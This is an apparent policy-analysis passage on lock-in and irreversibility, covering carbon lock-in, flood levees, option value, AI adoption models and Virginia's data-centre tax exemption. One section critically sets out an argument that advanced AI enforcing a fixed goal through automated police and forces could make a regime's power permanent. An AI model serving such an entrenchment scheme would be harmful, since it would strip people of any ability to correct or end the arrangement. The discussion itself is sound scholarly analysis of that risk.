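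Habits and expectations make an early commitment hard to reverse even when nobody lobbies to keep it. David (1994), in *Why Are Institutions the 'Carriers of History'?*, points out that shared experience lets people predict one another's behaviour and so coordinate without central direction. He compares an organisation's internal codes and channels of information to long-lasting equipment. A hospital's abbreviations, for example, appear in no contract and cost nothing to cancel, but a ward that changed them overnight would make dangerous mistakes. Skills can also fade. An office that leaves all its drafting to an AI system may find after five years that nobody there can do the work unaided.

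Research on fossil fuels shows how these channels combine. In *Understanding carbon lock-in* (2000), Gregory Unruh introduced the term "carbon lock-in" and argued that fossil-fuel technologies and the institutions around them grew up together and now keep out cleaner alternatives, even some that would pay for themselves. For example, fuel taxes fund roads, which make it practical to live in places that people can reach only by car. Karen Seto, Unruh and colleagues sorted the causes into three groups in *Carbon Lock-In* (2016): infrastructure and technology, institutions, and behaviour. Removing one cause may change little. A city that buys good electric buses will still have suburbs too spread out for a bus route, planning rules that require parking spaces, and residents who have never taken a bus. An official who says a measure is easy to reverse because its contract is short has considered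 only one channel.

### When protection increases the danger

The American geographer Gilbert White noticed in the 1940s that flood defences could increase flood losses. Levees, the raised banks that keep a river off the surrounding land, stop the small floods that would remind people of the danger. The land then looks safe, and people build on it. In a 1958 survey of American towns, White and his colleagues found that building on flood plains had kept growing even as the government spent heavily on protection.

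Suppose a river floods a plain with 100 houses once every ten years on average, or an average of ten flooded houses a year. A levee that fails only once a century would cut that average to one. But if people feel safe and keep building until there are 2,000 houses, the average rises to 20 a year, and all 2,000 flood at once when the levee fails.

Popular Science's *Why so many climate adaptation schemes fail* describes a similar case in Bangladesh, where levees against cyclones and storm surges gave people a false sense of security and encouraged them to settle in dangerous areas. Later disasters killed even more people along the Jamuna River. The article gives no death tolls, and population growth would have raised them somewhat anyway. Larger losses do not by themselves show that a levee was a mistake, because thousands of people may have used the land for decades. It is more useful to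 compare a levee alone with a levee combined with limits on building behind it.

Saving water can limit a city's later options, as building a wall can, although it seems much less risky. In *The Dynamics of Vulnerability and Implications for Climate Change Adaptation*, Dilling, Daly and colleagues studied how American city water systems had responded to drought. One concern was "demand hardening", in which lasting water savings leave less use to cut in an emergency. Suppose a household uses 400 litres a day, 150 of them on its lawn. In a drought, it can save those 150 litres by not watering. If it replaces the lawn with gravel, it saves that water every day but can no longer make the same cut in a drought. The city is safer if it keeps the saved water in its reservoir, but if it promises the water to a new suburb, it faces the next drought with more customers and less scope to reduce their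 use.

Managers in ten of the 19 cities in the analysis reported that their drought measures limited flexibility, though most were still satisfied with their efforts to save water. The interviews recorded managers' opinions, not how the cities coped in a later, worse drought, so they show that the problem is plausible and that managers recognise it, but not how large it is.

The same project reviewed more than 100 publications and drew out six reasons why preparing for today's climate may not prepare a place for tomorrow's:

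- A community that can handle moderate extremes may be helpless against larger ones.
- Coping with routine bad years is different from adapting to a lasting change.
- The society around the measure keeps changing.
- Experience of ordinary bad weather may not prompt people to prepare for something new.
- Short-term fixes can use up long-term flexibility.
- A measure can shift the harm to other people or to another part of the system.

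Dilling and colleagues concluded that well-resourced water systems should discuss trade-offs instead of "no regrets". In their published review, *The dynamics of vulnerability* (2015), they accept that dealing with existing weaknesses helps with the current climate, but say this may not be enough for a changed one. They object to assuming that a measure that helps now must also help later, but they do not say that cities should stop saving water.

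### When lock-in is somebody's fault

The economists Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, published in 1995, made the best-known objection to all this. Earlier choices obviously affect later ones, they argued, but that is a long way from showing that anyone made a mistake. They separated three degrees of path dependence:

- **First degree, harmless.** An early choice still shapes the present, but no better choice was available. Someone who once parted their hair on the left may do so for life and lose nothing.
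- **Second degree, unforeseeable loss.** Another path would have been better, but nobody could have known this at the time.
- **Third degree, avoidable loss.** A better option was feasible, the knowledge needed to choose it existed, and people still took the worse one.

A loss counts against the decision-maker only if it was avoidable. Liebowitz and Margolis thought avoidable losses were rare in markets, because anyone who spots a better path can profit by moving people onto it. In Arthur's own example, a firm that owned technology B could pay the first ten adopters a little over 6 points each and the next ten a little over 3, or about 90 points in all. B would then match A without further payments and would soon overtake it. Over a hundred adopters, B yields 300 points more than A, so the firm could recover that money by charging later customers. Arthur had ruled this out by assuming that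 nobody owned either technology.

Video recorders are an example of a market where an early lead did not last. Sony launched its Betamax format in April 1975 and had the American market almost to itself for two years. Then machines using the rival VHS format arrived, and by the middle of 1979 they were outselling Betamax by more than two to one. VHS won because it offered longer recording times, which customers wanted. Technical reviews found no consistent difference in picture quality, contrary to the popular story that the market locked in the worse format.

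Liebowitz and Margolis had also attacked the keyboard story. As Puffert reports, they showed that the experiments in favour of Dvorak's layout were dubious, and they cited other studies that put its advantage at 2 to 6 per cent at most. But they did not answer David's account of how QWERTY won, which depends on who taught the first touch typists. His explanation of the layout's rise therefore holds up better than his claim that it was the wrong one. Galbraith and Kay (2025) continue the argument in *QWERTY the search for optimality and IP complementarity*, writing that David's article firmly established two misconceptions in many people's minds.

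Laboratory evidence also supports the sceptics. Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021) quotes the economists Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan, whose 2009 experiments found no case of a market stuck with an inferior product. They concluded that the danger lay "more in the minds of theorists" than in real markets. The experiments are good evidence about how people choose between products in a laboratory, but weaker evidence about a ministry with a five-year contract, thousands of trained staff and an election next spring.

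Pierson makes the most important reply for public policy, which is that the remedies Liebowitz and Margolis describe need an owner who can collect the gains. Nobody can patent a better constitution or raise venture capital against the benefits of a better regulator, so governments may not correct their mistakes even if markets correct most of theirs. Liebowitz and Margolis themselves mention in a footnote that politicians may deliberately make a bargain hard to change.

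An early choice may have created the costs that now make switching unattractive, as David (2000) points out in *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for 'historical economics'*. Liebowitz and Margolis would say that staying put is efficient if switching would cost more than it gained, but that does not justify the early choice. Before the year 2000, for example, organisations had to repair old software that could not handle the new date. By then the repairs were a sensible investment, but different programs and data formats might have been trivial to modify.

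It can also be hard to say what people knew at the time, because those who know about a risk often don't make the decisions. In Bangladesh, according to Popular Science, women who gathered snails and other food from the floodwater knew that flood-control works threatened their living, but the project teams did not take their needs into account. The teams could have learned of the threat by asking them. *Beyond unintentionality* (Shah, Haverkamp and colleagues, 2025) argues that failures of adaptation are now too common to count as accidents, and that they follow predictably from unequal power. Their frequency weakens the excuse that nobody could have imagined a failure, but showing that officials could have foreseen a particular one still takes evidence about that project.

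The dispute shows that persistence alone does not prove lock-in. A town may have kept the same library for a century because it is still the best use of the building. To show lock-in, an investigator has to identify a better alternative and the switching cost. Newcomers' choices can help test for that cost. If schools opening this year choose a different AI assistant while older schools stay with the original, the switching cost is probably holding the older schools back. If new schools also choose the original, the investigator has to find out whether they chose it because it is good or because so many others already use it.

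Assigning blame also requires evidence of what the decision-maker could have known. The five-year tutoring contract, for example, was the better choice on average only if fast AI progress was very unlikely. Suppose the ministry signs it, progress turns out to be fast, and the schools do much worse than they would have with one-year licences. The ministry was unlucky if it had good grounds for putting the chance of fast progress at 2 per cent, but it made an avoidable mistake if its own advisers had said 20 per cent. The loss is the same in both cases, so an auditor can tell them apart only if the ministry recorded its estimate and the alternatives it rejected before signing.

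## Weighing the options closed by acting against those closed by waiting

A commitment that binds later governments may still be worth making, because waiting closes options too. Once an analyst knows how a measure would bind, the third step is to estimate what it would rule out and compare that with what delay would rule out.

### What it is worth to wait

Two papers from 1974 put a value on keeping a choice open. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) considers wild land that somebody wants to develop before anyone knows how valuable it is in its natural state. *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (Henry, 1974) considers a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forest. Henry proved that planners who replace uncertain values, such as the forest's, with averages make irreversible choices too often, even if they don't mind taking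 risks. A planner can keep the forest and still build the road in ten years, but can't bring the old forest back after building, even if the forest turns out to matter more.

Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied similar reasoning to business in their 1994 book *Investment under Uncertainty*. A company that builds a factory gives up the chance to wait for news about prices. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, quotes their view that this loss is "an opportunity cost that must be included as part of the cost".

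Suppose a regional health service can spend $100 million on an AI system that reads medical scans. The system will be worth $180 million if it works well in ordinary hospitals and $60 million if it doesn't, and the two outcomes are equally likely. Another region is already running a trial that will show within a year which outcome is correct. The table gives net gains in millions of dollars, with no discount for later money.

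| Choice | System works well | System works badly | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commit now | 80 | −40 | 20 |
| Wait, then buy only if the trial succeeds | 80 | 0 | 40 |
| Wait, if the delay costs 10 | 70 | −10 | 30 |
| Commit now, with a right to leave and recover 90 | 80 | −10 | 35 |

Committing now gains $20 million on average, so it would pass an ordinary cost-benefit test. Waiting gains $40 million, because the service avoids the purchase if the trial fails. The $20 million difference is the option value. If the service has to spend $10 million to keep its old equipment running for another year, whatever the trial's result, waiting gains only $30 million but is still the better choice.

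An exit right can make committing now the better choice. If the service can return a disappointing system and recover $90 million, its worst loss falls from $40 million to $10 million. Committing now then gains $35 million on average, which is more than waiting gains, though waiting would still win with $40 million if delay cost nothing. In a negotiation, the service needs an exit right that recovers more than $80 million for committing now to be better than waiting. It should pay at most $5 million extra for one that recovers $90 million.

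Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, argues that one should invest only when delaying the project would cost more than the information gained by waiting is worth. The size of this option value is therefore an empirical question. The OECD found few studies that had measured it, and their results differ. In a study of Costa Rican forests, uncertainty about the forests' value justified more conservation, but it mattered much less than ordinary questions such as how to count the benefits to the rest of the world. In a survey about cleaning up a lake in Iowa, 158 people implicitly valued a year in which to learn more at over 75 per cent of what they would pay for the improvement.

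### What the arithmetic takes for granted

The case for waiting assumes the trial's result will be clear. Suppose the result is right only three times out of four. The health service would still buy after a good result, but it would sometimes buy a bad system or reject a good one. Waiting would then gain $25 million on average, or $15 million after the cost of delay, and committing now would be better even without an exit right.

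The option also has to remain available. If there is an even chance that the supplier withdraws its offer during the year, the average gain from waiting halves to $20 million before any cost of delay. Waiting and committing are then equally good, so any cost of delay makes committing better.

Sometimes waiting won't teach anyone more before a decision has to be made. *Investment Decision Making Under Deep Uncertainty* (Hallegatte, Shah and colleagues, 2012) describes an engineer planning a water project in Ghana. One climate model predicts 20 per cent more rain by the end of the century, and another predicts 30 per cent less. The researchers assume that such disagreements will last for years and probably longer, so the engineer gains little by waiting for the models to agree and would do better to choose a design that performs acceptably in both climates. The OECD likewise says that delay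 has no value if it can't resolve the ignorance.

A short delay can resolve some uncertainties in AI policy but not others. A hospital trial can show within a year how accurately a system reads scans, but AI's effect on employment over twenty years cannot be tested before the next budget. An official who proposes to wait should therefore be able to say what the government expects to learn, from whom and by when.

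Hallegatte and colleagues use "deep uncertainty" for situations in which experts don't know the odds or can't agree on them. An exit right also helps in these situations. If delay costs $10 million and there is no exit right, the health service should commit now only if the chance of success is above 75 per cent. With the right to recover $90 million, committing now is better than waiting if the system works and just as good if it doesn't, so the service can decide when to commit without knowing the odds. It still needs to estimate whether the chance of success is above about 11 per cent, which is enough to make the system worth buying.

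### Damage that waiting makes permanent

Irreversibility can also be a reason to act early. Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, distinguishes two kinds with opposite effects on timing. A power company that installs equipment to clean its smoke can't get the money back if the smoke proves harmless, which favours waiting. Greenhouse gases stay in the air for many years, and the damage to a forest or a lake may be permanent, which favours acting now. A standard cost-benefit test leaves out both effects, so it can lead to a policy being adopted too early or too late.

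In the simplest version of Pindyck's model, a government can pay once to end a form of pollution for good, while the harm from the pollution rises and falls unpredictably. The government should act when the harm reaches a trigger level. Uncertainty raises this trigger above the standard test's by a factor of γ/(γ − 1), where γ is a number above 1 that falls as uncertainty grows. With a discount rate of 4 per cent a year, no trend in the harm, and typical yearly swings of 20 per cent, γ is 2, so the government should wait until the harm is twice as high as the standard test requires. But the trigger also depends on how long the pollution lasts. If it never clears, the trigger is half what it would be if 4 per cent cleared each year, which cancels the doubling.

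So irreversibility alone is not enough to decide whether to act or wait. Pindyck cites a similar result from Charles Kolstad. If cutting emissions involves no sunk costs, the prospect of learning quickly is a reason to pollute less now, but if some of the cost is sunk, uncertainty could justify polluting either less or more.

The British scholar David Collingridge described a related problem in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't yet know what needs changing. By the time they understand its harms, so much depends on it that change is slow and expensive. He mentioned a British royal commission from the early years of motoring, which thought the car's most serious problem was dust from untarred roads. By the time traffic and sprawl were obvious, people had already arranged their towns around the car.

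In the scanning example, the health service could wait a year and still have the same choices. Collingridge's dilemma makes timing harder because other people adopt the technology in the meantime, so waiting brings better information but leaves fewer options. Collingridge recommended preferring decisions that people can easily correct once they discover a mistake.

*What We Don't Know About AI and What It Means for Policy* (Macgillivray, 2024) makes a similar case for acting early. Macgillivray, a former Biden administration official, argues that because nobody knows whether advanced AI will be cheap and widespread or expensive and held by a few companies, governments should write adaptable rules rather than delay. His model is the American fuel-economy standards. When Congress created them in 1975, it didn't know whether car makers could meet them, so it set targets and left the methods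 to the industry and the Department of Transportation. Real-world fuel economy had almost doubled by 2022.

The example also shows the limits of adaptable rules. Macgillivray acknowledges that the standards stagnated from 1985 to 2011, so a government that can revise a rule may still leave it unchanged for decades. A government that waits to write any rule also has to allow for the years it takes to set up a capable regulator.

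### Slow adoption or early trials

Two economic models reach different conclusions about how fast to adopt AI, mainly because they make different assumptions about how people discover harm.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, imagine an economy in which each sector uses either an old technology or a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have very harmful uses, which they call a disaster. If a disaster happens, some of the sectors that have adopted the technology can't switch back. They suggest that secondary schools, for example, might be unable to give up language models even after it became clear that pupils were learning less.

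In this model, people learn by waiting, whether or not anyone uses the technology, because each year without a disaster makes it less likely that one is coming. In the researchers' illustration, that chance starts at 20 per cent, and a disaster, if one is coming, arrives after 20 years on average. By the model's formula, the chance falls to about 8 per cent after 20 quiet years and about 3 per cent after 40. If a disaster struck, half of the sectors using the technology would be stuck with it, and the yearly damage in each would be between one and five times the value of what it produces.

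The safest sectors should adopt the new technology first and the most dangerous last. If the old technology improves by 2 per cent a year and the new one by 2.6 per cent, the last sectors should adopt it after about 40 years. If the new one improves by 3.8 per cent, they should wait almost 60 years.

In the model, a better technology should spread more slowly because the damage it can do grows along with its abilities. Suppose a sector is stuck with damage that starts at $1 a year and grows at the same rate as the technology improves. At the model's discount rate of 4 per cent, the present value of that damage is about $71 if the technology improves by 2.6 per cent a year, but $500 if it improves by 3.8 per cent. Faster improvement also means that more of the present value of the technology's benefits comes from later years, so a few years' delay takes away only a small part of it.

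The general argument for caution is stronger than any particular number of years, because these figures depend heavily on the assumptions. The 60-year case uses a growth rate just below the discount rate, which makes distant damage count almost as much as damage today. The model also assumes that the two technologies are equally good at the start, so society loses very little by waiting in the first years. In the 40-year case, it keeps every sector on the old technology for about 18 years. A tool that was already much better than what it replaced would be worth adopting sooner. Where the possible damage is small compared with a sector's output, faster improvement speeds up adoption instead of slowing it. Acemoglu and Lensman add that faster adoption could also be right if rules can prevent misuse.

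They also find that private firms adopt too quickly, because each firm considers only the damage it would suffer itself. A single tax on using the technology can slow adoption overall, but it can't change which sectors adopt first. They therefore suggest that governments could keep the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen, while letting other sectors use it.

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, replies that some harms appear only when people use a technology. He calls this "learning by doing", as opposed to the "lab learning" that Acemoglu and Lensman assume. If use is the only way to discover these harms, a government will not learn about them by delaying adoption.

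The imaginary education ministry can illustrate his two-period model. Suppose the tutoring assistant brings benefits of 10 a year if every school uses it, with a 35 per cent chance that it also does damage of 30 a year. On average it loses 0.5 a year, so the ministry would never adopt it if it had no way to learn whether it was harmful. If every school tries the assistant in the first year, the ministry is certain to discover any harm. If half of them try it, the chance of discovering harm is 50 per cent, the same as with a laboratory test. After the first year, the ministry extends the assistant to every school unless it has found harm. The table gives the average total over two years, excluding the cost of the test.

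| First year | Schools can withdraw | Schools can't withdraw |
|---|---|---|
| No use and no test | 0 | 0 |
| Laboratory test only | 3 | 3 |
| Half of schools use it | 2.75 | 1 |
| All schools use it | 6 | −1 |

If schools can withdraw, the ministry should let all of them try the assistant. It expects to lose 0.5 in the first year, but it then has a 65 per cent chance of gaining 10 in the second. If schools can't withdraw, this policy is the worst option and the laboratory test is the best. If no usable test exists, the ministry should start with some of the schools. Gans finds the same pattern algebraically. When people can learn about a technology only by using it, the prospect of learning speeds up adoption if adoption is reversible. If it is irreversible, that prospect makes an optimistic government more cautious, but it may give a pessimistic one a reason to try a technology it would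 otherwise avoid.

Laboratory tests work best for products that behave the same way outside the laboratory, such as medicines and building materials. They are less reliable when people change their behaviour in response to the product. Gans suggests that AI in schools might at first make pupils' work harder to assess and so demotivate them, but later give them more personal teaching. A short test could therefore lead a ministry to reject something useful.

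His model has its own weakness, the assumption that full use reveals any harm by the end of the first period. A decline in children's reading might take five years to show. By then, schools would find it very hard to leave a trial they could have left in the first year. A trial therefore needs an end date and a way to measure the harm that people fear, as well as a right to stop.

Who collects the evidence also matters. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024), in *Robust Technology Regulation*, point out that developers are often best placed to learn about a technology's harms, but have little incentive to report what they believe if the regulator disagrees with them about how far to develop it. A ministry that relies on its supplier to say whether the assistant harms reading may learn very little from a trial.

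The two sides are closer than their models imply. Acemoglu and Lensman accept that people may learn from early use, and say this could justify adopting the technology in a few sectors as an experiment. Gans (2024), in *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, expects some of AI's unintended consequences to be hard to reverse, and calls for more small-scale experiments while the damage can still be limited. Both positions allow a small trial that people can stop, and neither gives much support to a nationwide commitment from the first day.

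### Could advanced AI make an arrangement permanent?

The costs considered so far are large but limited, since contracts expire and equipment wears out. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* that advanced AI could make a few arrangements last as long as civilisation does, and the philosopher William MacAskill develops the argument in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). They consider a feature of society locked in once the range of ways it could turn out in the long run has become much smaller, rather than when it is expensive to switch.

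The argument begins with why past regimes ended: rulers died and their successors had other ideas, new inventions upset the balance of power, and rivals invaded. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) might remove these causes. Suppose one state or alliance dominates the world and wants to preserve a constitution. It could build an AGI whose goal was to enforce that constitution, put it in charge of automated police and armed forces, and store copies in several places. It could also reload the original from time to time to check that later versions had not drifted from that goal. MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the American constitution.

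A government would not need the whole system at the start. MacAskill describes leaders who secure power for 10 years and use that time to secure another 20, then 40, and so on, which he calls "lock-in escape velocity". Suppose such a regime has a 90 per cent chance of surviving each stage. It would then have about a 48 per cent chance of surviving seven stages, or 1,270 years. If each stage lasted only 10 years, its chance of lasting that long would be less than one in 100,000. The argument therefore depends on whether each success makes the next period of power longer. Even then, a fixed 10 per cent risk at each stage would eventually end the regime, so to be permanent, it would need the risk to keep falling.

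MacAskill thinks events of this kind are fairly likely within the lifetimes of people alive today, though he is not confident of it. He expects the variance in the value of the future (how widely the possible outcomes are spread) to fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or an AI takeover. This estimate is a personal judgement, not derived from a model.

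Holden Karnofsky, who has argued that this may be the most important century in history, also names lock-in as one of the weakest points in his own case. In *Weak point in "most important century"*, on Cold Takes, he calls his main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy" and notes that no detailed technical report supports it.

The scheme for enforcing a constitution also needs five things to go right. Someone has to build AGI and give it exactly the intended goal, the AGI has to keep that goal as it learns, no rival can be strong enough to interfere, and those in power have to want the arrangement to last. If each had a 60 per cent chance and they were independent, the chance of all five would be about 8 per cent. They are not really independent, since a state that solved the technical problems might also gain the power to stop its rivals. Even 8 per cent would be a large risk for something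 that might never end.

MacAskill lists rulers who used purges to entrench themselves, including Hitler, Stalin and Pol Pot, as evidence that people who can hold on to power will try to. But Hitler's regime lasted 12 years and Pol Pot's less than four. These cases are good evidence of motive, but the claim that such an attempt could succeed permanently depends on technology that nobody has yet used in this way.

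Critics outside this group object to how people use such forecasts. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* argues that the promise of imminent AGI makes AI's present course look inevitable and skews many debates about AI's effects on society. An official who believes the future will soon be fixed may rush to join the winning side, and so help bring about the concentration of power that worries MacAskill. This is reason for suspicion when someone uses the argument to sell a project, but it doesn't show that lasting control is impossible.

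Policymakers will find it even harder to know which way a particular measure pushes the long-term future. MacAskill himself says that an effect must be predictable as well as lasting to count against the view that our influence on the distant future washes out. Nobody can predict how a school contract signed this year will affect the world in a thousand years. Fear of permanence can also lead to opposite conclusions. A government might refuse to bind its successors because its own values could be wrong, or bind them tightly because a later tyrant might do worse. If an analyst multiplied a tiny probability by the value of an endless future, the result would outweigh every ordinary drawback and could justify almost anything.

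The argument is more useful as a warning sign. For most AI measures, it is enough to consider how hard exit would be over the next few decades. But a few might let someone stop everyone else from ending the arrangement, for example through control over automated police or an AI-enforced treaty with no end date. In those cases a formal right to exit is worth little, because the people it is meant to restrain could block its use. The analyst should then give much more weight to keeping power divided, even if that causes considerable delay.

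### Four questions for any AI measure

The same four questions, starting with the baseline, apply to a tax break, a computing centre, a training course or a new regulator. A measure with a high exit cost and determined defenders may still be right if waiting would be worse. The table shows how the questions apply to the ministry's five-year tutoring contract.

| Question | What to find out | The tutoring contract |
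|---|---|---|
| Compared with what? | The best smaller, later or reversible version, as well as doing nothing | One-year licences, which do $50 million better if AI improves fast |
| At what exit cost? | The money, time and retraining needed to leave, both now and after several years | Payments until the fifth year, then retraining teachers and moving millions of records |
| Defended by whom? | Who would lose if the measure ended, and whether they could prevent it | The supplier, teachers who have built lessons around the product, and the exam board |
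| At what cost of delay? | What people would lose by waiting, what they would learn, and whether the option would still be there | A year without the assistant in most schools, while a trial in a few of them tests its effect on reading |

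## Judging data-centre tax breaks and the power supply built for them

American states compete for data centres mainly by exempting the equipment inside them from sales tax. These exemptions can be hard to repeal, even though repeal takes only an ordinary vote of the legislature. In 2026 the Virginia Senate spent four months trying to end one and failed. Utilities also build power stations and lines for the data centres that the exemptions attract, and this infrastructure remains for decades whatever the legislature decides.

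### Why the cost of an exemption keeps growing

Suppose a company fills a data centre with $1 billion of servers in a state with a 5 per cent sales tax. An exemption saves it $50 million on that purchase and the same amount each time it replaces the servers, typically every five years. Over twenty years it buys four sets, so the state forgoes $200 million. A forecast that counted only the first purchase would miss three quarters of the lost revenue.

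The total depends on how fast companies replace their servers and what the new ones cost. If this company kept each set for seven years, it would buy three sets in the same period and the state would forgo $150 million. If it replaced them every five years and each set cost 50% more than the last, the state would forgo about $406 million.

The legislature also does not control how many companies claim the exemption. Grants stop when the programme's budget runs out, but an exemption usually has no ceiling, so its cost rises with every new site and every equipment replacement. An official at Virginia's legislative audit commission told Virginia Business to expect such increases.

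The National Taxpayers Union (2026), which campaigns for lower taxes, denies that states are giving anything up. Most states exempt most business equipment, so it regards the exemption for servers as ordinary treatment, not a subsidy. There is a sound reason to exempt equipment. If a furniture maker pays tax on a saw and passes it on in the price of a table, the customer pays tax on the tax.

This dispute is about the baseline. The exemption is expensive if the state would otherwise tax servers, but costs nothing if it would tax no business equipment anyway. The Union's baseline fits Virginia rather badly, because a company there normally has to invest $150 million, create 50 jobs and sign an agreement with the state to qualify, conditions that a rule for ordinary business equipment would not need.

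### What Virginia gets for its money

Virginia created its tax exemption in 2008 for a single county that hoped to attract an Apple data centre, according to an opinion column in Cardinal News (2026). Apple chose North Carolina, but lawmakers extended the exemption to the whole state in 2010. A budget analyst told SWVA Today that the original estimate of the exemption's cost was $2.2 million.

Northern Virginia is now the largest data-centre market in the world. Companies saved about $1.3 billion through the exemption in the 2024 fiscal year and $1.9 billion in 2025, according to the Virginia Department of Taxation's *Biennial Data Center Retail Sales and Use Tax Exemption Report* (2026). Those figures include local sales taxes and rest on the companies' own reports, which the department did not check. Bloomberg Government puts the cost to the state in 2025 at $1.6 billion.

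The Joint Legislative Audit and Review Commission (JLARC) investigates state programmes for Virginia's legislature. Its report *Data Centers in Virginia* (2024) credits the industry with 74,000 jobs and $9.1 billion of economic output a year, just over 1 per cent of the state's totals. About 59,000 of those jobs come from the construction phase. Some 1,500 people may work on a site at the height of building, but a typical finished data centre has about 50 full-time workers.

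The benefits therefore depend on continued construction, while companies keep saving tax as long as they replace servers. Companies reported 9,395 direct jobs in the 2025 fiscal year, which puts the tax savings at about $207,000 per job, roughly twice what JLARC says a data-centre worker earns. This comparison understates the exemption's benefits while construction is booming, because it leaves out builders and suppliers, but it would become fairer if construction slowed.

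### Would the data centres have come anyway?

JLARC estimated in 2019 that 90 per cent of the investment by companies using the exemption would not have come to Virginia without it. That is a share of money rather than of projects, but it is the closest available measure of how many decisions the exemption swayed.

The tax department's report uses the 90 per cent figure to compare Virginia with and without the exemption. It estimates the state and local taxes that investments from the 2024 and 2025 fiscal years bring in over five years. The table gives the results in billions of dollars. The last row adds a case that is not in the report, in which a quarter of the investment would have come without the exemption.

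| Case | Taxes collected | Cost of exemption | Net revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the exemption | 5.35 | 3.23 | 2.11 |
| No exemption, 10 per cent of investment still comes | 0.86 | 0 | 0.86 |
| No exemption, 25 per cent still comes | 2.14 | 0 | 2.14 |

On the department's assumption, the exemption leaves Virginia's governments about $1.25 billion better off. But the gain disappears if a quarter of the investment would have come anyway, because without the exemption those companies would have paid sales tax as well as the other taxes.

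The evidence on that point is weak. Data-centre companies told JLARC that the exemption was a key consideration, but they had an interest in saying so. JLARC writes that nobody can determine its importance precisely. It notes that California and northern New Jersey, which have no such exemption, have small markets for places so close to Silicon Valley and New York, but expensive land and power could also explain that. Bloomberg Government's *Backlash Spurs Review of Data Center Tax Breaks* (2026) reports that opponents point to signs that much of the construction would go ahead without tax breaks.

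The department's method may also overstate the exemption's benefits. It adds together two overlapping five-year periods and treats existing jobs as saved by the exemption in both, so it appears to count some of the same workers' taxes twice. It also assumes that a data centre might close if the state did not help it buy new equipment, although the report notes that the cost of building a data centre encourages companies to keep using it.

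Two thirds of the taxes in the department's estimate go to local governments. JLARC counts only the money that returns to the state, which it estimated in 2024 at 48 cents for every dollar of exemption, compared with 41 cents for Virginia's average business incentive. By November 2026 its staff had a new estimate of 22 cents, according to Potomac Local News' *Virginia data center tax break returns 22 cents per $1* (2026). The state treasury therefore loses money on the exemption, even while some counties collect a lot of tax revenue.

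In Loudoun County, data centres supplied 31 per cent of local revenue in the 2023 fiscal year, and officials used some of it to lower property-tax rates. Mecklenburg County used its data-centre revenue to build schools. Data centres also bring few families who need school places or roads, so counties keep more of the money than they would from a factory. But the amount depends heavily on local tax rates. JLARC estimates that $150 million of computer equipment would bring one county $10.8 million over five years and another only $0.4 million. A county that cuts its rate to attract a data centre can therefore lose most of the benefit it wanted.

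### Smaller versions of the same tax break

Virginia's exemption looks better when compared with other incentives than when judged by the money it returns to the state. According to the column in Cardinal News, each $1 million of exemption supported 84 jobs and $6.1 million of personal income, far more than the state's other tax exemptions did. But in the same JLARC figures, $1 million of grants supported 137 jobs and $15.1 million of income. Grants might do worse if the state spent $1.9 billion a year on them, because it would run out of good projects. Even so, their results are a reason to ask whether part of the money would do more good elsewhere.

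The column also argues that abolishing the exemption is the only sure way to find out whether data centres need it, but that this would be a drastic experiment. If the industry left, Virginia would lose the tax revenue it had hoped to collect.

A partial exemption would be a less drastic test. JLARC suggests that companies could pay a sales tax of perhaps 1 or 3 per cent instead of the state's full 4.3 per cent. A 1 per cent tax on the $33.2 billion of exempt purchases in the 2025 fiscal year would have raised about $332 million if companies had bought the same amount. Before raising the rate, officials could check whether new projects had slowed. JLARC thinks a higher rate could drive away some existing data centres, but notes that northern Virginia's other attractions make this less likely.

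The state could also exempt only the first set of servers and tax the replacements. In the $1 billion example, it would forgo $50 million instead of $200 million. Most of the jobs come during construction, so this version would limit the tax break to the period when the public gains most. Companies would value it less, because they choose sites by comparing the costs of ownership over 15 or 20 years. Some might build in another state, and all of Virginia's neighbours have exemptions.

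That competition makes the exemption look more necessary to each state than it is to the country. JLARC counted 34 states with such an exemption in 2024. Virginia may lose a project to North Carolina if it alone ends its exemption, but if every state did so, many of the same projects would go ahead because companies would still need to put their data centres somewhere.

### A promise that runs to 2050

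Virginia's exemption expires in 2035, which should make it easier to end, but the date has also given the industry something to lobby against. George Mason University (2022) reported that the date already worried developers, who make some decisions 20 years ahead, and suggested that the state consider revising it.

The next year, lawmakers offered an extension to 2040 for a company that invests at least $35 billion and creates 1,000 jobs, and to 2050 for one that invests $100 billion and creates 2,500. By the end of 2024 only Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud-computing business, had secured the extension, though JLARC said several others might be interested. A legislature that wanted to end the exemption completely in 2035 would have to decide what to do about Amazon's extension.

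People disagree about how firmly these promises bind the state. E&E News' *Virginia Dems clinch deal to tax data centers* reports that Governor Abigail Spanberger and Democrats in the House of Delegates argued in 2026 that repeal would amount to breaking a contract. But Christopher Miller, who heads a Virginia environmental group, told SWVA Today that each agreement contains a warning to companies that the exemption is subject to change, and automatically incorporates any change the legislature makes.

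Both sides may be partly right. JLARC's warning about legal challenges concerns a separate grant agreement, which Amazon negotiated on the assumption that it would receive the extension. So the state might be able to tax most companies without breaching any agreement, yet still face a lawsuit from Amazon, the largest. An analyst can settle much of this by reading the agreements, but damage to the state's reputation for keeping its word is harder to estimate.

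The Virginia Senate proposed a budget amendment that would have ended the tax exemption on 1 January 2027, eight years early. The House refused, and lawmakers finished their regular session without a budget. Under a compromise reached in June, the exemption stays, but data centres pay a new tax of 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour of electricity, which should raise $600 million in each of the next two years, according to WTOP (2026). A data centre that drew 100 megawatts all year would pay about $9.6 million.

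The new tax recovers less than a third of what companies saved through the exemption in 2025. But it shows one way to correct a commitment without formally withdrawing it, and unlike the exemption, it rewards companies for using less power. The Franklin News-Post reports that Louise Lucas, who chairs the Senate's finance committee, said she would keep pushing to repeal the exemption.

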